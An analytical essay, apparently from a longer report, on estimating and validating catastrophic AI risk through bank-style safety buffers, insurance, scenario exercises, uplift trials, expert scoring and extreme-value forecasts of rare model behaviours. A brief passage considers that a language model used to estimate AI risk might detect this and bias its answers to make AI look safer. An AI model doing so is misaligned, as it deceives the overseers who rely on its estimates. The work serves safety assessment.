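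However, the value of this precaution depends on the safeguards it triggers. An early alarm gives a company time to prepare, but it doesn't determine what the company must do if its safeguards aren't ready in time. Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy included commitments to pause, but Mehta reports that version 3.0 replaced them with "Frontier Safety Roadmaps" and "Risk Reports".

### Bank-style buffers for AI

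Mehta's proposal, published in July 2026, would attach numbers to these decisions. It borrows from Basel III, the package of bank rules that followed the financial crisis, and applies to AI systems that developers use internally. These are often a company's most capable systems, and few rules cover them. A developer's buffer would consist of restrictions and checks, such as more testing, less network access and slower expansion, rather than the capital that banks hold. Three measures would determine how large the buffer must be.

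*Effective compute-at-risk* estimates how much damage a model could do if it acted against its developer's intentions:

ECAR = *C* × *A* × *R*

*C* is the effective computing power used in training. *A* is the model's autonomy on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is the most autonomous system in the industry. *R* is the model's reach, the share of users and other systems it could affect, relative to the most widely deployed model.

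In Mehta's invented example, a research agent has a *C* of 3 × 10^26 operations, an *A* of 0.70 and an *R* of 0.15. About 400 researchers use it, but it can also write to a system that feeds software into the company's products. Multiplying *C*, *A* and *R* gives 3.15 × 10^25. The company has not fully disclosed the agent's tools, so an assessor can say only that *A* is between 0.55 and 0.85, and puts *R* between 0.10 and 0.25. The rule uses the top of both ranges, which gives 6.4 × 10^25. The strictest tier starts at 5 × 10^25, so the agent falls into it only because of the uncertainty.

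This amounts to a safety multiplier of two, but it depends on how much the assessor doesn't know. A company that disclosed more could narrow the ranges and escape the strictest tier. This gives developers a reason to be open, whereas a fixed multiplier would penalise open and secretive companies equally.

*Cumulative red-team hours* measure how thoroughly people have tried to break the model. Mehta multiplies each group's hours *h* by a weight for independence, ι, and a weight for access, α, then adds up the results:

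CRTH = Σ *h* × ι × α

| Testers | Hours | Independence | Access | Weighted hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company's own team | 1,200 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 360 |
| Outside contractors | 400 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 196 |
| A government institute | 80 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 32 |
| Total | 1,680 | | | 588 |

The strictest tier requires 1,000 weighted hours, so the agent fails. Mehta calls the access weights "illustrative placeholders" and says all the thresholds in the example are illustrative too. If the company's own testers had an independence weight of 0.65 instead of 0.3, the total would be 1,008 and the agent would pass.

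The *alignment robustness score* runs from 0 to 1 and measures how consistently a model behaves safely under hostile prompts, in long tasks and in unfamiliar conditions. Mehta describes its inputs but gives no formula. The agent scores 0.62, below the required 0.75. Because the agent is in the strictest tier and has now failed on both testing and robustness, the company must cut its access to the product software until an independent audit, restrict its network connections, stop giving it new users or tools, and commission an outside evaluation.

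The ECAR formula has a weakness that would be familiar to a bank regulator. If a model is completely isolated, *R* is zero, so the estimated damage is also zero, however capable the model is. Mehta adds a small minimum value of *R* for highly capable models. This is another case where a floor is needed, because multiplying an estimate of zero by a safety factor still gives zero.

Measuring autonomy and reach against the industry's leaders is harder to defend. If a competitor released a system twice as autonomous as any before it, the *A* of the agent in the example would fall by half, and its cautious ECAR would drop to 3.2 × 10^25. The agent would leave the strictest tier without having changed. Mehta wants the scale to move with the industry and proposes a separate index that tightens the rules when capabilities surge. But a scale with a fixed reference point would be safer for deciding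 what a single system may do.

Companies would also try to manipulate the numbers. Mehta points to a Basel rule for banks that use their own models to calculate risk-weighted assets, the total on which their capital requirement is based. The total they use cannot be below 72.5% of what a standard formula gives. The equivalent for AI would be a standard table for assigning *A* and *R*, and companies would publish both their own figure and the standard one.

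Nobody can yet use outcomes to correct these measures. Mehta proposes exercises in which one team simulates an incident such as the theft of a model, another responds, and observers record how quickly the defenders act. These exercises would test the response but not whether a model with twice the ECAR is twice as dangerous. Mehta acknowledges that the measures are estimates built on other estimates and could provide false assurance. AI capability has no balance sheet to audit, no market continuously reprices a developer's risk, and no central bank can step in after a failure. Mehta wants pilot projects to calibrate or disprove the measures, so nobody should yet treat the figure of 1,000 hours as a safety standard.

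### The price of a loss nobody has seen

An insurer that underestimates a risk loses its own money, so its margins are worth studying. Trout and colleagues give a basic formula for pricing cover for AI agents, which multiplies the cost of an incident by its probability per use and the amount of use. If a customer-service agent makes a $20,000 mistake in one out of 100,000 conversations and holds a million conversations a year, the expected annual loss is $200,000.

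Insurers have little AI loss data, and it goes out of date quickly. Trout and colleagues suggest estimating the frequency of mistakes from tests that simulate normal use, and their cost from similar human mistakes and from red-teaming. They also say that red-teaming bounds the worst losses, which is too optimistic. Red-teaming can show that a large loss is possible, for example by finding a way to steal customer data, but finding nothing doesn't rule one out.

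An insurer can adjust its price for good safeguards. Nuclear insurers have varied premiums by up to about 40% based on engineers' safety reports, and cyber insurers offer discounts of up to 25%. These adjustments reward care, but they are much smaller than the tenfold errors possible in an estimate of a rare catastrophe.

For rare losses, it matters more whether many customers will claim at once. Trout and colleagues call this *accumulation risk* and consider it the greatest uncertainty in pricing. Three companies supply the underlying models for over 80% of business deployments, so one defect could affect thousands of policyholders.

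Suppose an insurer covers 100 companies for $100 million each, and each company has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of claiming the full amount. If the failures are independent, the chance of more than two claims in a year is about 1 in 6,600, so a reserve of $200 million will nearly always be enough. If all 100 companies use the same AI model and can fail only together, the insurer needs $10 billion. If the investors who supply the reserve want 5% a year for putting their money at risk, the insurer must pay them $10 million a year in the first case and $500 million in the second.

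| | Independent failures | One shared failure |
|---|---|---|
| Expected yearly payout | $10 million | $10 million |
| Reserve | $200 million | $10 billion |
| Yearly cost of the reserve | $10 million | $500 million |
| Total premiums, before expenses | $20 million | $510 million |

The expected payout is the same in both cases, but the premiums differ by a factor of about 25. Tripling the expected payout to be safe would add $20 million, which is far too little for an insurer that wrongly assumed the companies would fail independently. If the insurer knows that the companies will fail together, a threefold error in the probability only changes the correct premium from $510 million to $530 million. A full reserve protects against errors in the probability of a loss, but not against a loss larger than the cover the insurer sold.

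An insurer can avoid the problem by excluding such losses from its policies. Trout and colleagues think accumulation risk is low now or manageable through exclusions, though they expect this to change quickly. An exclusion gives the insurer a complete safety margin, but it doesn't prevent the harm, and somebody else has to pay for it. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, insurers withdrew cover for terrorism, and the lack of insurance grounded commercial flights and halted large construction projects.

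*Catastrophe bonds* can raise money for the reserve. Investors put up the full amount in advance, earn a high return if nothing happens, and lose their money if the catastrophe occurs. Some economists hope the price of such a bond would reveal how likely investors think the catastrophe is. Trout and colleagues doubt this would work well, because AI developers know far more about their systems than investors do.

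### The nuclear precedent

The nuclear industry faced the same difficulty when it was new. The US Price-Anderson Act covers the cost of a reactor accident in layers. Ordinary insurers pay roughly the first $500 million and the nuclear companies together pay about the next $13 billion, with the government as a backstop. These sums are based more on what each group can pay than on any estimate of the worst accident. Similar sums could be far too small for an AI catastrophe. Trout and colleagues use the COVID-19 pandemic as a reference point for an AI-assisted biological attack, and put its health-related losses in the United States at over $10 trillion, more than 700 times the two private layers combined.

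Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, proposed a similar regime for AI. The developer of a leading AI model would have to carry insurance, and it alone in the supply chain would be liable for a catastrophe, even if it had not been careless. The law would cap its liability at a sum well above what it could pay from its own resources. Trout doubts that a cap much higher than, say, $200 billion would make developers any more careful, and expects it would only make them do less. The cap keeps the premium affordable by leaving losses above it with the victims or the taxpayer, so it works against a safety margin.

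Trout would make insurance compulsory partly because liability alone does too little to make a developer careful if the developer could never pay for a catastrophe in full. Another reason is the *winner's curse*. Suppose five insurers estimate the fair annual premium for a risk at $4 million, $7 million, $10 million, $13 million and $16 million. The average, $10 million, is correct, but if each insurer charges its own estimate, the customer chooses the cheapest and that insurer loses an average of $6 million a year. Insurers therefore charge extra when a risk is uncertain, and the spread of the estimates gives some evidence of how much extra they need. Trout thinks AI developers face the same curse, since the company that most underestimates the danger will push ahead fastest. Under compulsory insurance, that company would pay a premium based on a more cautious estimate than its own.

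Insurers might also make catastrophes less likely. Nuclear insurers send engineers to inspect plants. One industry-owned insurer requires its members to belong to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and shares good practice. When one company ignored the institute's warnings, the institute raised them with the company's board and the federal regulator, and the company's two top executives lost their jobs.

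Trout summarises why other scholars are less hopeful about regulation by insurance: monitoring is expensive, safety research benefits competitors who did not pay for it, and customers may take an insurer's advice and then leave. Trout replies that these problems would largely disappear for AI catastrophes, because insurers would have to pool their money and customers would have to buy insurance. Trout may be right about the incentives to do research, but a pool without competitors is under less pressure to get the price right, and if one committee sets the premium, a mistake can affect the whole industry.

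Evidence on whether cyber insurance improves security is mixed. Trout and colleagues report that scholars are generally sceptical, partly because criminals may prefer victims whose insurer will pay. They also cite a German survey in which losses to insured businesses rose by about 70% in four years, compared with 250% across the economy. Some of that difference could be because careful businesses are more likely to buy insurance. Trout and many of the report's other contributors work for insurance companies or related businesses, which stand to gain from a larger market.

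The nuclear regime has never had to pay for a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl or Fukushima. Trout and colleagues point out that it has made the government a modest profit, but a guarantee against a rare disaster nearly always makes a profit until the disaster happens. The profit is therefore no better evidence that the layers are adequate than any other clean record. Better reasons to copy the regime are that it gave private companies the confidence to build reactors and gave insurers a reason to inspect them.

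### Writing the disaster first

Nuclear insurers also had engineers' models of how a reactor could fail. For AI, somebody first has to imagine the failure. American terrorism insurers already work from imagined attacks. One official exercise required them to estimate their losses from a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a particular Tuesday. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes making such exercises routine for AI.

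An agency would write a detailed story of a catastrophe. In one example, a terrorist uses an AI system to design a nerve agent and spreads it in 20 New York subway cars. A separate group of insurance underwriters would estimate how often to expect such an event and how much it would cost. The agency would add the result to a running total, publish it and write the next story. The total is the expected yearly loss from events that have happened, plus each imagined event's yearly rate times its average cost.

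Suppose, with invented figures, that AI incidents of known kinds cost $40 million a year. Underwriters then assess three stories:

| Scenario | Yearly rate | Loss | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regional power failure | 1 in 200 | $4 billion | $20 million |
| Worldwide cyberattack | 1 in 1,000 | $50 billion | $50 million |
| Pandemic | 1 in 10,000 | $1 trillion | $100 million |

The total rises from $40 million to $210 million. Here the allowance for events that have never happened comes from particular scenarios instead of a fixed factor, so anyone who thinks it is too large can say which scenario is wrong. This approach also directly addresses missing scenarios, which multipliers handle badly. But almost half of the total comes from the pandemic, whose rate is the hardest to estimate. If that rate were 1 in 1,000, the total would be $1.11 billion.

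Carpenter and colleagues calculate how much expected loss an analyst misses by not doing such exercises. If she would have noticed a share π of the imagined risk anyway, she misses (1 − π) times the expected loss from the imagined events. With π at 25%, she would miss about $128 million of the $170 million in the table. This measures her error only against the underwriters' figures, and Carpenter and colleagues concede that without an observed catastrophe there is "no reality check" on those figures. They assume that the underwriters' mistakes are random and average zero, which would make the total less precise but not systematically too low. Writing more stories will not reveal whether the underwriters are consistently too optimistic.

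Underwriters must also decide how detailed each scenario should be. A bomb at one street corner at one particular hour has a probability of almost zero, so the scenario has to represent a wider class of attacks. If the classes overlap, the total counts some risks twice, and if they are too narrow, it omits the risks that fall between them. Carpenter and colleagues recognise that the events must be distinct before anyone can add them up, but do not say how much detail underwriters need.

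The method provides no margin for catastrophes that nobody has imagined, and Carpenter and colleagues warn that analysts who have worked through many scenarios may become overconfident about the rest. An agency could track how much each new scenario adds to the total. If the fiftieth adds as much as the fifth, the list is far from complete. Finding that new scenarios add almost nothing is weaker evidence that the list is complete, because the writers may just have run out of ideas.

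## Which parts of an AI risk model can be tested without a catastrophe?

Jackson and colleagues recommend *partial validation*, which means testing single inputs or steps of a risk model when nobody can test the whole. For example, an underwriter can't check the estimated yearly rate of an imagined pandemic against real ones, but researchers can test some of the steps in the scenario behind that rate. They write down what the model predicts for one step, run an experiment on that step, and compare the result with the prediction. They need to write the prediction down first because a modeller who already knows the result can usually explain why the model allowed for it.

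The steps leading to a catastrophe are easier to test than the catastrophe itself because each step succeeds far more often than the whole sequence. A 1 in 10,000 probability of catastrophe may come from four steps that each succeed one time in ten, and a trial with a few hundred people is enough to measure a 10% success rate.

### Novices in a laboratory

In the summer of 2025, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues tested a common worry, that AI could help untrained people do laboratory work they could not otherwise do. Their study, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), randomly divided 153 people with little or no laboratory experience into two groups. One group of 76 could search the internet but not use AI. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety filters that screen for dangerous requests.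 For eight weeks, participants worked alone with a harmless virus on tasks resembling the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff judging their samples did not know which group each sample came from.

The main outcome was completing all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed all three. The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI either cutting the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubling it.

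Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues later combined the evidence from all five tasks in the trial, including two outside the core sequence. They estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success at a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 stages tracked. It did best at growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group. Even so, both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource.

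Before the trial, specialists and experienced forecasters predicted success rates of 12% without AI and 27% with it. If 27% had been right, the chance of four or fewer successes among the 77 people with AI would have been about one in a million. The evidence against 12% is weaker, because five or fewer successes among the 76 people without AI would then happen about 9% of the time. The trial also does not rule out the predicted ratio between the groups, 2.25 (27 ÷ 12), which is inside both intervals.

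### What the trial can correct

A biological risk model that used 27% for this step should now use something near 5% for novices with mid-2025 AI. That change alone lowers its estimate for such attackers by a factor of about five. A model that instead multiplies a baseline by the effect of AI could replace 2.25 with 1.42, which lowers the estimate by about a third. But a cautious modeller would use the top of the interval, 2.62, which is a larger effect than the forecasters had predicted. This gives the step a safety margin based on data, a factor of about 1.8 over the central estimate of 1.42.

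The trial's results can't correct the model's other estimates. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and a stock of materials, and some tasks were simpler than the real ones. Nobody had to obtain a dangerous pathogen, produce it in quantity or release it, and the trial didn't measure how many people would want to. It also excluded trained biologists, who may be better at spotting an AI system's mistakes. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case, since AI models, the tools built on them and people's skill at using them keep improving.

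The trial was also small, with only about a 36% chance of detecting a difference if AI had doubled the odds of success. If the success rate without AI is 6.6%, reliably detecting a doubling of that rate would take roughly 300 people per group. For a step that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, it would take more than 23,000 per group. Trials are therefore least able to detect an effect on the hardest steps, which may be the ones that prevent most attacks.

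In principle, a trial can also test whether steps are independent. If half the participants complete one task and a fifth complete another, independence implies that a tenth will complete both. If nearly a fifth do, multiplying the two rates underestimates the chance of completing both. Hong and colleagues' data don't allow a clean test, because some tasks were open only to people who had completed others.

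### On a screen and on paper

Tests on computers had suggested a much larger effect. One of the trial's authors wrote in a post for METR (2026) that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, also from February 2026, novices worked through eight sets of biology problems. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87).

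That is nearly three times the effect that Hong and colleagues estimated for a typical laboratory task. The two trials measured different things, so the comparison is rough, but a modeller has to choose which result to use for each step. The computer result suits steps that an attacker would carry out at a desk. Using it for the laboratory work as well would make the estimate for that step about three times too high.

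In a larger trial, described in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) had 527 non-experts write plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. Some had a search engine, some had an AI model that Amazon had not yet released, and some wrote a plan without AI and revised it with AI the next day. Specialists scored the plans without knowing who had used AI. The researchers counted an increase in scores as material only if it was statistically significant and covered at least a tenth of the scoring scale, both for plans written from scratch and for revised ones.

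Only the radiological plans met this standard. After Amazon added safeguards and repeated the test, the model no longer met it. Repeating the test is a good use of a trial because it checks the safeguards as well as the danger. But the standard mainly protects against false alarms. A real effect can fail to meet it, so a risk model should use the measured increase and its upper limit instead of assuming the increase is zero. The controlled comparison makes the scores more useful, but they are still expert judgements about what would work, because nobody carried out the plans.

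Cyberattacks are easier to test, because volunteers can attack a mock network and researchers can see whether they get in. Jackson and colleagues mention trials in which novice hackers attempt a challenge with unrestricted access to an AI model. Murray and colleagues want to publish their risk models' predictions before such trials, and think this may be the least noisy check available.

### Scoring the experts

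Where no trial exists, the inputs are opinions, but an analyst can still test the people who give them. The mathematician Roger Cooke devised a method in which the analyst mixes the questions she cares about with others whose answers she knows or will soon learn. Experts answer each question with a low, a middle and a high value, which they think the truth has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. If an expert's probabilities are accurate, then over many questions about 5% of the true answers will fall below the low value, 45% between the low and the middle, 45% between the middle and the high, and 5% above the high.

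The *calibration score* is roughly the probability that an expert whose ranges are accurate would stray at least this far from those proportions by chance. If the answers to ten questions fall 0, 5, 4 and 1 across one expert's four bands, that expert scores about 0.68. If they fall 3, 2, 2 and 3 across a second expert's bands, that expert scores about 0.002, because ranges that should miss one answer in ten missed six. Anyone can avoid misses by giving enormous ranges, so a second score is higher for narrower ranges. Each expert's weight is the product of the two scores, so if both experts gave similarly narrow ranges, the first would count several hundred times as much as the second.

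Murray and colleagues gave their experts some calibration exercises but weighted all the experts equally. Cooke's method could have given less weight to the overconfident ones. Suitable test questions are hard to find, however. An expert who knows how much ransom hackers collected last year may have no idea what hackers would do with an AI system that does not exist yet. Asking experts to predict the unpublished result of a trial like Hong and colleagues' would be a much better test, but there are few such trials.

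SaferAI used falsified estimates to test the review process, as Murray and colleagues describe. The researchers warned a cybersecurity expert that a ransom scenario might contain false values, then changed three of its twelve probabilities and the reasons given for them.

| Step in the attack | Original | Falsified | Reviewer's comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running the attackers' code | 50% | 85% | Probably a little high, maybe 60% |
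| Gaining administrator rights | 70% | 90% | A little high |
| Gathering confidential files | 90% | 25% | Not a significant obstacle |

Each comment leaned towards the original value, but this is weaker evidence than three out of three suggests. There was only one reviewer, he expected false values, and two of his objections were mild. The published log gives his comments on the false estimates but not on the nine genuine ones, so readers can't tell how often he objected to those. The largest change was by a factor of 3.6, and he might not have noticed a much larger error in a small probability, since 0.1% and 1% both look small. The test also can't show that the original values were right, because a reviewer notices numbers that conflict with what people in his field believe and will approve a wrong number if the whole field is wrong in the same way.

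### Forecasters who erred in both directions

The predictions for the laboratory trial came from a survey of 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virology experts and 30 "superforecasters", who have excellent records in forecasting tournaments. Parry, Williams and colleagues describe the survey for the Forecasting Research Institute in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. On average, the respondents expected far more people to succeed with AI than actually did.

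In an earlier study by the same institute, participants made the opposite error. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* asked 46 experts and 22 generalist forecasters for the yearly risk, in 2028, of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert estimated 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI reached several abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. Participants did not expect these abilities before 2030, but *Forecasting Biosecurity Risks from LLMs*, a post about the study, reports that further research with SecureBio indicated that AI already had some of them.

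So forecasters underestimated how quickly AI would improve on tests and overestimated how much it would help in a laboratory. These errors push a risk estimate in opposite directions, but there is no reason to expect them to cancel out. A modeller can deal with them separately by making one forecast of when AI will pass a given test and another of how much the risk rises once it has. New test results can quickly correct the first forecast. For example, if AI already has the abilities behind the 1.5%, the experts' answers imply that the risk today is five times the baseline. Trials can partly correct the second forecast, and Hong and colleagues' result is a reason to doubt that passing a written test raises the risk that much.

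The annual rates of 0.3% and 1.5% remain almost untestable, because ten years without such an epidemic would have a probability of 97% at the lower rate and 86% at the higher one.

### AI systems in the role of experts

Human experts are scarce, so SaferAI used a language model to simulate five experts in most of its cyber scenarios. Forecasting contests provide some evidence about whether AI can stand in for experts. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) compared AI models with people by their *Brier scores*, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is one if the event happened and zero if it didn't. The best models appeared to beat the human crowd but did significantly worse than a group of expert forecasters. Most questions in a risk model are also harder to score, because nobody finds out the answers.

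Murray and colleagues therefore tested whether the simulated experts' estimates were sensible. The estimates rose when the AI in the scenario could solve harder tasks, and they changed coherently with the attackers' skill and the target's defences. They also closely matched the estimates of one of two groups of human experts. Describing the same AI systems by their scores on one hacking benchmark rather than another changed the estimated effects by at most 3.6 percentage points. Jackson and colleagues accept that such estimates can be coherent and point in a plausible direction, but say that nobody has shown they are accurate in absolute terms. The five simulated experts are one model given five job descriptions, so averaging their answers reduces random variation but not mistakes that the model makes in every role.

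Jackson and colleagues also raise the objection that using a language model to estimate AI risk is circular, because the model is itself the kind of AI being assessed. It was trained on the same reports about hacking that human experts read, so its agreement with them adds little evidence, and it may miss weaknesses that its developers have also missed. A model that can detect when it is being used to assess AI might also bias its answers to make AI look safer.

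Simulated experts can still be useful despite the circularity if there is an outside check. An analyst can score them on the kind of questions Cooke used, provided the answers appeared after the model's training ended, and can compare models from different developers. These checks would expose ordinary bias, but not a system that answers test questions honestly and distorts only the estimates that nobody can check. Human experts employed by AI companies have a similar conflict of interest, so replacing simulated experts with people reduces the problem only if those people are independent.

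### Checks inside the model

Some checks, such as sensitivity analysis, need no outside data. For example, an invented risk model might multiply three inputs with central values of 40, 1% and 1%, which gives 0.004 catastrophes a year. A sensitivity analysis changes one input at a time and recalculates the estimate.

| Input | Central value | Plausible range | Catastrophes a year |
|---|---|---|---|
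| Attacks a year | 40 | 20 to 80 | 0.002 to 0.008 |
| Share that succeed | 1% | 0.5% to 4% | 0.002 to 0.016 |
| Share of successes that become catastrophic | 1% | 0.1% to 10% | 0.0004 to 0.04 |

A researcher who can run only one trial should use it to study the last input, what turns a successful attack into a catastrophe, because most of the uncertainty would remain even with a perfect count of attacks.

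Changing one input at a time does not show how the inputs combine. With all three at the top of their ranges, the model gives 0.32 catastrophes a year, far more than the three separate increases added together. *Shapley values*, from game theory, divide this rise fairly among the inputs. The analyst raises the inputs one after another in every possible order and averages how much each adds. The catastrophic share accounts for 46% of the rise, the success rate for 34% and the number of attacks for 20%.

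Jackson and colleagues suggest checking whether this ranking stays the same when different experts supply the inputs. If it does, the model is at least internally coherent. If a second panel ranks the success rate first, the ranking depends on which experts the analyst asked, and she should not use it to decide where to spend money.

A stable ranking doesn't show that the estimate is right, because the ranking depends on how wide the ranges are relative to their central values. If every number in the table were ten times too high, the true rate would be a thousandth of the estimate, but the ranking and the percentages would be the same.

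Analysts can also compare models that separate teams have built. Suppose a second team estimates 0.04 catastrophes a year instead of 0.004 because it assumes that one software flaw can affect thousands of companies at once. By comparing the models, analysts would learn that this assumption is worth investigating, which neither team could have learned from its own sensitivity analysis. Jackson and colleagues also suggest combining models, as weather forecasters do, but forecasters weight each model by how well it has predicted the weather, and catastrophe models have no such record.

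Analysts learn less when two teams agree than when they disagree, especially if both teams used the same incident reports, benchmarks and experts. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that comparing methods can't rule out that all of them are wrong. In nuclear power, for example, two analyses agreed that the 1975 estimate of reactor meltdowns could not be too low by more than a factor of four. Most later counts imply a larger error, although chance may explain part of it.

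### Backtesting on ordinary losses

Hackers cause losses every year, so modellers can backtest a cyber risk model on harms far smaller than a catastrophe. They give the model only the information available at the end of one year, then compare its predictions of the next year's attacks and losses with what happened. Murray and colleagues say that if a model predicts a tenfold increase in damage and consistent records show no effect, this is significant evidence against the model. One of their own models predicts that the number of certain ransom attacks per criminal group will rise substantially once AI can complete every task in the BountyBench benchmark, and they expect the rise to be large enough for security companies to notice.

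A test on past data can be unfair because the experts who supply the inputs may remember what happened, and a language model may have been trained on accounts of it. Predictions published in advance avoid this problem, but they can't be tested until the outcomes are known.

The workshop behind Jackson and colleagues' paper identified several problems with the data, including the disagreements over damage and the missing records of AI's role. Many incident reports also don't specify which tools or abilities the attackers used, and developers may publicise successes and leave out failures. As more hackers use AI, fewer attacks without it remain as a baseline. Jackson and colleagues think that trials with recruited participants may eventually be the only way to measure AI's effect. Murray and colleagues add that AI abilities and attack rates are changing at the same time, which makes it hard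 to attribute a rise in attacks to any particular improvement in AI.

Because of these problems, a backtest can detect only large effects. If two estimates of last year's losses differ by a factor of three, a backtest can't test a predicted increase of 50%, but it should detect a tenfold increase. Using one source throughout helps, because a source that always captures a fifth of losses still shows the right growth rate. But if a new reporting law raises the share it captures from 20% to 30%, recorded losses grow by half without any change in crime.

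We could learn little about enormous losses even from perfect data on ordinary ones. Suppose two risk models both correctly predict 50 losses above $10 million a year, but one assumes a tail index of one and the other a tail index of two. Both would pass a backtest on those losses, but the first predicts a loss above $1 billion every two years and the second predicts one every 200 years.

### Which errors each test can find

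Ranked by how directly they compare a risk model with the world, the tests come out like this:

| Test | What it can detect | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled trial | A wrong figure for a step that volunteers can safely attempt | Very rare steps, attackers' intentions |
| Backtest on ordinary losses | Large errors in the total, whether from inputs or structure | Errors confined to extreme losses |
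| Questions with known answers | Overconfident or biased experts | Mistakes on unfamiliar questions |
| Comparison of separate models | Assumptions on which modellers differ | Assumptions they share |
| Sensitivity analysis and ranking | Unstable results, and the inputs where an error would matter most | Whether any input is wrong |

Trials come first because they replace an opinion with a measurement, but their results go out of date quickly. Jackson and colleagues recommend listing every assumption in a risk model with the evidence for it, and reviewing the list when something relevant changes, such as the release of a much more capable AI model. The laboratory result would be among the first to review, since it applies to the AI of mid-2025.

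Missing scenarios are the hardest error to find, because most tests check only what the modeller has already written down. Researchers run trials on steps in the model, and experts answer questions about its inputs. A backtest can sometimes help, because losses well above the prediction may mean that the model lacks a route to harm. But none of these tests can detect a missing scenario that has not yet caused ordinary losses.

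## Can the rate of rare AI failures be extrapolated from tests?

When testers find no failures, the rule of three gives them only an upper limit on the failure rate. After a few thousand tests, that limit is far too high to be reassuring, because people send AI systems billions of requests a day. But testers can also score how close the system came to failing in each test, then extrapolate from the highest scores to failures too rare to have appeared.

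### Extending a tail

Hydrologists estimate floods worse than any on record with *extreme value theory*, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. One of its main results is that above a high enough threshold, the tails of very many distributions have nearly the same shape, the *generalised Pareto distribution*. Among values above a threshold *u*, the share that exceed it by more than *y* is approximately

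(1 + ξ*y*/σ)^(−1/ξ)

Here σ sets the scale and ξ the shape. If ξ is positive, the tail is a power law with tail index 1/ξ. If ξ is zero, the formula becomes e^(−*y*/σ), which falls much faster. If ξ is negative, no value can exceed the threshold by more than σ/|ξ|. The analyst picks a threshold, fits σ and ξ to the values above it, and extends the curve.

Suppose a company loses more than $10 million in one year out of ten, and the fit gives σ = $5 million and ξ = 0.5. The loss exceeds $100 million in (1 + 0.5 × 90/5)^(−2), or 1%, of those bad years, so a loss that large should come once in 1,000 years. With ξ = 1/3 and the same σ, it should come once in about 3,400 years.

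The tail's shape matters more the further the analyst extrapolates. In a power law, the one-in-a-million loss is 10 times the one-in-1,000 loss if the tail index is three, about 32 times if it is two, and 1,000 times if it is one. Estimating the index takes many extreme values, which are scarce by definition. An analyst who estimates an index of 2.5 from 50 extreme losses has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1.8 to 3.2, so the multiple could be from 9 to 46. This range assumes the same power law holds out to the one-in-a-million loss, which the analyst can't confirm from 50 losses.

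### From a thousand queries to a hundred thousand

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) applies extreme value theory to AI models, mostly Anthropic's. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so it may refuse a dangerous request 9,999 times and answer it once. The paper defines a query's *elicitation probability* as the chance that a single answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. If the behaviour is writing one particular sentence, researchers can calculate this chance from the probability the model gives each successive word, so they can measure a chance of one in a billion without waiting for the sentence to appear.

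For each of 19 questions about dangerous chemical and biological substances, they had an AI model write 100,000 queries that might draw out the answer. They treated 100 to 1,000 of these as a test before release and another 10,000 to 90,000 as use after release. The forecast then takes three steps:

1. Convert each test query's elicitation probability *p* into a score, −ln(−ln *p*), and keep the ten highest scores.
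2. Fit a straight line to the logarithm of the share of queries that exceed each score. The theory predicts a straight line if the tail of the scores is of the ξ = 0 kind.
3. Extend the line to the score that only one query in 100,000 should exceed, for example, and convert this back into a probability.

The table applies this to invented test results. For simplicity, the line runs through two points instead of ten.

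| Number of queries | Highest elicitation probability | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Test |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Test |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 15 | Forecast |

The test results are 10^−6 and 10^−4. The exponent shrinks by a third, from −6 to −4, and the method assumes that it will shrink by another third with every further tenfold increase in queries. If the second test result had been 1 in 30,000 instead of 1 in 10,000, the forecast for 100,000 queries would be about 1 in 310 instead of 1 in 60, so a threefold change in one measurement changes the forecast fivefold.

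In the experiments with dangerous substances, 72% of the forecasts of the highest elicitation probability were within a factor of ten of the true value. The share was 86% when Jones and colleagues extrapolated from 900 queries to 90,000. However, the average error across all the forecasts was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so the other 28% must have missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average. Some of those misses may concern probabilities too small to matter. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

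Counting one exact sentence misses every other way to give the same information. In a smaller experiment, the researchers therefore drew at least 100 answers to each query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked each answer for a key term. The average error was 0.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 1.5. But this was an easier task, because a behaviour that shows up in a few hundred answers is not very rare.

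The deployments in these experiments were at most about three orders of magnitude larger than the tests. Jones and colleagues think the method could extend to billions of queries with only slightly more extrapolation, but going from 1,000 queries to a billion is six orders of magnitude, twice as far as they checked.

### A forecast that was always too low

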